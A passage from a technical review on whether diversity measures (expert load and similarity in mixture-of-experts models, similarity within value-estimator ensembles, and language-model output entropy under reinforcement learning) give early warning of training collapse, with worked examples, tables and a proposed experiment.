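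It is unclear how far any of this applies to real language models. In Khanh and Hoa's model, the healthy state has equal shares, whereas word frequencies in ordinary text are extremely unequal. Srivastava points out another difference. Without outside data or sampling noise, repeated training at a fixed temperature should make every Hill number with q above 0 change direction at a temperature of exactly 1. In the GPT-2 experiments, the change came at temperatures from 0.93 for the index that reflects only the most common word to about 1.00 for the exponential of the Shannon entropy.

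Slower recovery could be a more useful warning where conditions change gradually, for example if the share of human text in new training data declines from year to year. With a temperature of about 0.95 (α = 1.05), the threshold in Khanh and Hoa's model is a β of 4.8%. As β falls from 20% to 6%, the recovery time rises from about 6 rounds to 76. To detect this, an operator would need many rounds at each stage. Proverbio and colleagues had the same problem with honey bees. Language-model experiments usually stop after about ten generations, and even the 50 in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* are fewer than the 77 rounds that one disturbance takes to fade at α = 0.99.

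## Diversity followed through a single training run

A single training run can last thousands of steps, and engineers can log a diversity index at every one, whereas ten generations of models give only ten measurements. These logs should show whether the index changes before performance does. Researchers have tracked diversity during training in mixture-of-experts models, ensembles of value estimators for reinforcement learning, and the outputs of single language models.

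### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of a layer's sub-networks, called experts. In *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, for example, Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025) trained language models with 32 experts per layer and routed each token to four of them.

Such a layer can lose its variety through routing collapse, in which the router uses only a few experts. According to *Robust Experts* (2025), this happens because experts that get more inputs early on improve faster, so the router sends them even more, while the "dying" experts get too little training to catch up. Experts can also become redundant, meaning they all receive tokens but have learned the same thing.

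Siloing here takes the form of over-specialisation. *Beyond Independent Optimization* (2026), citing work by Sha, describes image generators that sent all tokens of one class to a single expert. This exceeded the expert's capacity, and a standard measure of image quality worsened by 8% to 15% for such classes.

Load entropy, a common index, is the Shannon entropy of the experts' shares of the tokens. If a layer has four experts and each receives 250 of 1,000 tokens, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, and the effective number of experts is 4, the highest possible. If three of the experts are then overwritten with copies of the fourth, the router still sends 250 tokens to each. The entropy stays at 1.39, so it can't reveal that the layer can now do no more than a single expert could.

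Omi and colleagues' index, pairwise expert similarity, measures how alike the experts' outputs are. They give every expert the same tokens, compute the cosine of the angle between each pair's outputs, and average over pairs and tokens. Identical experts score 1, and experts whose outputs are at right angles score 0. The index needs no labels, but it requires running experts that would otherwise be idle, which multiplied the computation by 3.6 to 4.9. The average can also hide duplication between a few experts. With 32 experts there are 496 pairs, so one pair of exact copies among otherwise unrelated experts raises the index by only 0.002.

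Load entropy can also differ between single tokens and the whole dataset. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, point out that each input can depend on a few experts while the total load stays balanced. The table shows this for four experts and four equally common kinds of token.

| State of the layer | Effective experts, total load | Effective experts, single token | Similarity of experts |
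|---|---|---|---|
| Each kind of token goes to its own, distinct expert | 4 | 1 | Low |
| The same routing, but the experts are copies | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All tokens go to one expert | 1 | 1 | Any value |
| The router gives every expert equal probability | 4 | 4 | Any value |

The first row could describe either useful specialisation or siloing, and removing experts would help to show which.

### What load-balancing losses change

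Engineers usually prevent routing collapse by adding a load-balancing loss to the training objective. For E experts, the standard version is:

balancing loss = α × E × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + …)

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, Pᵢ is the router's average probability for that expert, and α sets the strength. Without α, the loss for four experts is 1 if the load is even and 4 if one expert gets everything. The loss is also 1 for four identical experts with an even load, so it does not penalise redundancy. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the loss serves two purposes, preventing collapse and keeping the hardware evenly busy, and that too large an α interferes with learning language.

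A low balancing loss does not guarantee a balanced load. Suppose a router with two experts always picks the more probable one, and gives the first a probability of 0.55 on 90% of tokens and 0.05 on the rest. The first expert receives 90% of the tokens, but its average probability is 0.5, so the loss is 2 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 1, the same as for an even load. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch "token gerrymandering" and recommends recording which experts the router requests instead of relying on the loss.

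Omi and colleagues compared the standard loss with one that keeps the router's weight vectors close to right angles, so that similar tokens get similar routing. Without any balancing, the number of experts in use fell. Both losses kept all of them in use, but the resulting models differed:

| Larger model | Standard loss | Similarity-preserving loss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in use | All | All |
| Expert similarity (lowest layer value) | 0.0241 | 0.0028 |
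| Perplexity | 8.52 | 8.30 |

A count of active experts would have missed this difference. But even 0.0241 is close to zero, and the new loss also changed how tokens were routed, so lower redundancy may not explain the better perplexity. Most of the redundancy under the standard loss arose early in training. Omi and colleagues did not test whether this early redundancy predicted later perplexity.

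A more even load can also come with worse predictions. In one study, adding the standard loss to a method that balances load by adjusting the router's scores directly raised the average share of experts used within a text sequence from 51% to almost 100%, but perplexity worsened from 13.7 to 14.2. In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026), the standard loss gave the lowest perplexity, although its balance deteriorated after a change in the data and two other methods kept the load more even. The studies disagree about which method is best for perplexity, but the most even load did not give the lowest perplexity in either.

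The choice of loss also affects expert use in image models. *Design and Behavior of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Layers in CNN-based Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports that the standard loss kept several experts active, while an entropy-based loss left only a few active for most classes.

### Whether the load changes before performance

The clearest step-by-step record comes from *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its language model. During reinforcement learning, the load in one layer became much less even within 20 steps:

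| Load statistic | Start | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 0.78 | 2.0 |
| Busiest expert, relative to the mean | 6 times | 16 times |
| Experts with less than a tenth of the mean load | 0.5% | 22% |

The engineers then put the original router back into the step-20 model and left everything else unchanged. The load balance recovered almost completely, but benchmark performance stayed the same, so the imbalance had done no measurable harm by step 20. The engineers froze the router for the rest of their training, which kept the load stable, so the report does not show whether the imbalance was an early sign of later damage or harmless.

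A second study also restored diversity without a clear benefit. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026), in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a model with seven experts to recognise emotions from text, speech and body movement, without a balancing loss. The model used an average of 1.88 effective experts per input. Letting the three kinds of data influence one another before they reached the router raised this to 3.25. Accuracy rose only from 66.5% to 67.8%, with a 95% interval for the difference from −4.7 to +7.3 points, so a moderate gain or loss is still possible. They measured routing in three of the runs without this change, and the most collapsed of the three was the most accurate.

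Their index measures how widely the router spreads each input across experts, so it would also be low for a router that sent each emotion to its own expert. In the most collapsed run, however, two experts handled 99.1% of the test inputs, so that router did leave the others almost unused. The measurements come from finished models, so they don't show how much advance warning the index would give.

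Load statistics can also raise false alarms. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), an abrupt switch to new training data caused a sharp spike in imbalance that subsided over about 80 steps. Thresholds also need care. *Beyond Independent Optimization* counts an expert in a layer of 64 as collapsed if its share is below 1.56%, which is exactly an even share, so any imbalance means at least one expert counts as collapsed.

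Waiting for a spike to subside is harmful if the collapse is real, because neglected experts recover slowly. In the simplest case that Xu and colleagues analysed, with two experts and a steady training signal in favour of the neglected one, recovery time is inversely proportional to the router's starting probability for that expert, so recovery takes about ten times as long from 0.1% as from 1%. *Ban&Pick* (2025) also finds that routing settles early, before the experts have matured.

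*Motif 3* (2026), a report on another language model, says that routing in the earliest layers sometimes collapsed despite a stronger balancing loss. As soon as the engineers detected a collapse, they replaced the affected router with a copy from a neighbouring layer. Here a load index did work as a practical alarm for routing collapse. Showing that it also warned of worse language modelling would require a comparison with runs left unrepaired.

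### Ensembles of value estimators

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many methods train a network to estimate the total future reward, or value, of each action. The program then learns from the highest estimate, which tends to be too high because taking a maximum favours actions with positive errors. Combining several estimators can reduce this bias. Suppose two actions are both worth 10:

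| | Action A | Action B | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Member 2 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Average of the members (EnsembleDQN) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lower estimate for each action (MaxminDQN) | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If member 2 becomes a copy of member 1, both methods give 11 and the correction disappears. Similarity between members might therefore harm learning directly.

Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' internal representations as follows:

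1. Give both networks the same set of inputs and record the activations in one layer of each.
2. For each network, make a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs.
3. Centre the two tables and measure how closely they match, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Because the comparison uses relations between inputs, reordering a network's hidden units does not affect it. The researchers trained a two-member MaxminDQN ensemble for about 3,000 episodes of a simple game called Catcher, and computed CKA every 500 episodes. They describe four of the measurements:

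| Episode | Similarity between members | Average return (total reward) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Low | Relatively high |
| 1,000 | Very high | Low |
| 2,000 | Low | Relatively high |
| 3,000 | Very high | Low |

Similarity and returns moved in opposite directions at the same measurements, so the data don't show which changed first. If similarity rose 100 episodes before returns fell, a check every 500 episodes would usually show both changes at once. This is also a single run, and the decline in returns could have caused the rise in similarity, or a third change could have caused both.

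Accurate estimators of the same quantity must agree, so similarity alone is not a sign of failure. In Sheikh and Bölöni's introductory example, the similarity of two networks' outputs rose from 0% to 98% because both had learned the same sine wave.

### Penalising equality between members

To test whether more diversity would help, Sheikh and Bölöni added a reward for inequality to each network's training loss. They borrowed four measures from economics, including the Theil and Atkinson indices, but applied them to the size of each network's weights instead of to incomes. If ℓᵢ is the size for member i (the norm of its weights) and ℓ̄ is the mean over N members, the Theil index is:

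Theil = (1/N) × the sum of (ℓᵢ/ℓ̄) ln(ℓᵢ/ℓ̄)

One version of the Atkinson index is 1 minus the ratio of the sizes' geometric mean to their ordinary mean. Both indices are 0 for two members of size 10 and about 0.13 for two members of sizes 5 and 15.

Neither index measures what the networks compute. In a network with ReLU activations, doubling one hidden layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves every output the same but generally changes the overall size of the network's parameters. Two members could therefore become unequal in size and still make identical estimates. Constant offsets in jointly trained ensembles also raised a diversity index without adding useful variety.

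In practice, the members' outputs did become somewhat less alike. At the end of training, their CKA similarity was above 96% in almost all ordinary two-member ensembles and around 90% in the regularised ones. Returns improved on all three games:

| Game | Best regularised ensembles compared with ordinary ones |
|---|---|
| Catcher | Reached the best performance after about 2 million steps and stayed there; the ordinary versions took 3.5 to 4 million and then declined or fluctuated |
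| PixelCopter | At least twice the return, after a slower start for some |
| Asterix | At least 50% higher return, after a slower start |

These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because they show the best of five regularisers at the best strength for each game. But the benefit does not depend on choosing one particular regulariser, since the ordinary version had the lowest average score in every comparison, across all five regularisers and ensembles of two, three and four members.

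It is less certain that diversity produced the benefit, because changing the size of a network's weights can affect how it learns even when it is trained alone. Another experiment raises the same doubt. The ordinary ensembles did about as well on two of the games when all members started from identical layers as when they started from different weights. Initial diversity evidently mattered little there, though the members could also have become equally similar in both cases. A stronger test would change the weights' sizes by the same amount without changing how similar the members' estimates are.

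### The output entropy of a language model

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers. During this training they often log the model's entropy, which is its average uncertainty about the next token. Entropy measures the variety of a single model's outputs, so it can't detect whether the models in an ensemble have become alike.

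Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. After 800 steps, both figures were above 90%. The researchers found that one formula fitted the relation closely in all their experiments without special measures to control entropy:

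R = −a exp(H) + b

R is performance on validation problems, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. The term exp(H) is roughly the effective number of tokens the model chooses between. For illustration, take a = 0.1 and b = 0.6:

| Entropy H | exp(H) | Predicted performance R |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.72 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 49% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |

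At zero entropy the model always gives the same answer, and the formula predicts a ceiling of b − a, here 50%. Under this formula, performance therefore improves as entropy falls. Low entropy means that little further improvement is left, but not that performance will get worse.

Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of training for models in the Qwen2.5 family, then predicted performance over the next 200 steps. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points for mathematics and 1.2 for programming. At the final step, the errors were 0.5 and 1.9 points. This is the most accurate forecast in any of the three systems, but the formula has no term for time, so predicting performance at step 200 requires the entropy at step 200. Only the performance ceiling can be predicted from the early data alone, and that prediction assumes entropy will fall to zero. A useful comparison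 would be a forecast that extends the early performance curve.

### Why entropy and reward move together

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more probable. If the model already gives the right answer 90% of the time, rewarding it concentrates the probabilities further and lowers entropy, while rewarding a right answer that is rare spreads them more evenly and raises entropy. Cui and colleagues derive this from the covariance between an answer's probability and its advantage (how much better its reward is than expected). Early in training, the model's confident answers are often right, so entropy falls because the model is succeeding.

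Low entropy can still limit later learning. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model gives several answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The model therefore learns nothing from a question when all its answers earn the same reward. If the model gives eight answers to a hard question and each has a 10% chance of being right, the group contains both right and wrong answers 57% of the time. If the chance falls to 1%, this happens only 8% of the time. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a related theoretical result that low entropy limits the size of training updates.

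So low entropy plausibly causes a plateau, and experiments that slow the fall in entropy support this. According to verl's *Recipe* page, which presents Cui and colleagues' methods, limiting the updates on the tokens that reduce entropy most improved average results over GRPO by 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. These methods prevent a collapse during training, but the results don't show that a model can recover its performance after one.

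### Exceptions to the entropy formula

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may not be universal, because other researchers had seen different patterns. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found a clear exception with a mathematics model, showing that a model can improve without giving up entropy. They added a reward for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. After an initial dip, entropy returned to about that level, while accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of the model whose entropy had collapsed.

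The correlation between entropy and performance also depended on the task and on how Jin and colleagues scored it. They gave the model 64 attempts at each problem:

| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Share solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | +0.42 | +0.13 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | −0.13 | +0.59 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | −0.15 | +0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
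| IF-Eval (following instructions) | +0.63 | −0.32 |

On two of the mathematics benchmarks, higher entropy was associated with more problems solved at least once but not with higher average accuracy. An operator would have to decide which of these measures counts as performance before setting an alarm. Jin and colleagues also found that models with more severe entropy collapse were more overconfident and assigned probabilities that were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, a harm that accuracy alone would not reveal.

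Entropy can change even when there is nothing to learn. Training algorithms usually limit how far one update can change a token's probability, which is called clipping. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, with random rewards and under certain conditions, the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit lowers it. Changing a clipping limit could therefore set off an entropy alarm or hide a real collapse.

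Reducing entropy can also help. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses low entropy as the only reward, without using correct answers. High entropy does not guarantee progress. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, describes one in which entropy stayed high while accuracy repeatedly rose and fell. In another, a method for controlling entropy did not prevent a later collapse in the length of the model's responses.

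### Lead time, causes and recovery compared

| System | Did the index change first? | Did lost diversity cause the harm? | Did restoring diversity restore performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Load changed within 20 steps in MiMo-V2.6, with no measurable harm by then | Unclear for uneven load; redundancy went with worse perplexity in one comparison | Restoring the load left performance unchanged in MiMo-V2.6; using more experts brought no clear gain in emotion recognition |
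| Value estimators | No lead visible in one run measured every 500 episodes | Plausible, but the regularisers also changed the weights directly | Not tested after a collapse; regularisation from the start raised returns |
| Language-model entropy | Entropy fell as performance rose, and both levelled off together | Low entropy can limit learning, but performance can also improve without a fall | Not tested after a collapse; slowing or preventing the fall often helped |

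The missing experiment is feasible in all three systems, because engineers can save a copy of a model and continue training from it in several ways. When the index crosses a threshold chosen in advance, one copy would continue unchanged, a second would have its diversity restored, and a third would receive an equally large change that did not affect diversity. If the first and third later got worse and the second did not, the index would have given a useful warning, and lost diversity would be a likely cause of the decline. The MiMo-V2.6 engineers made the first two copies at step 20, but compared their performance only at that point.
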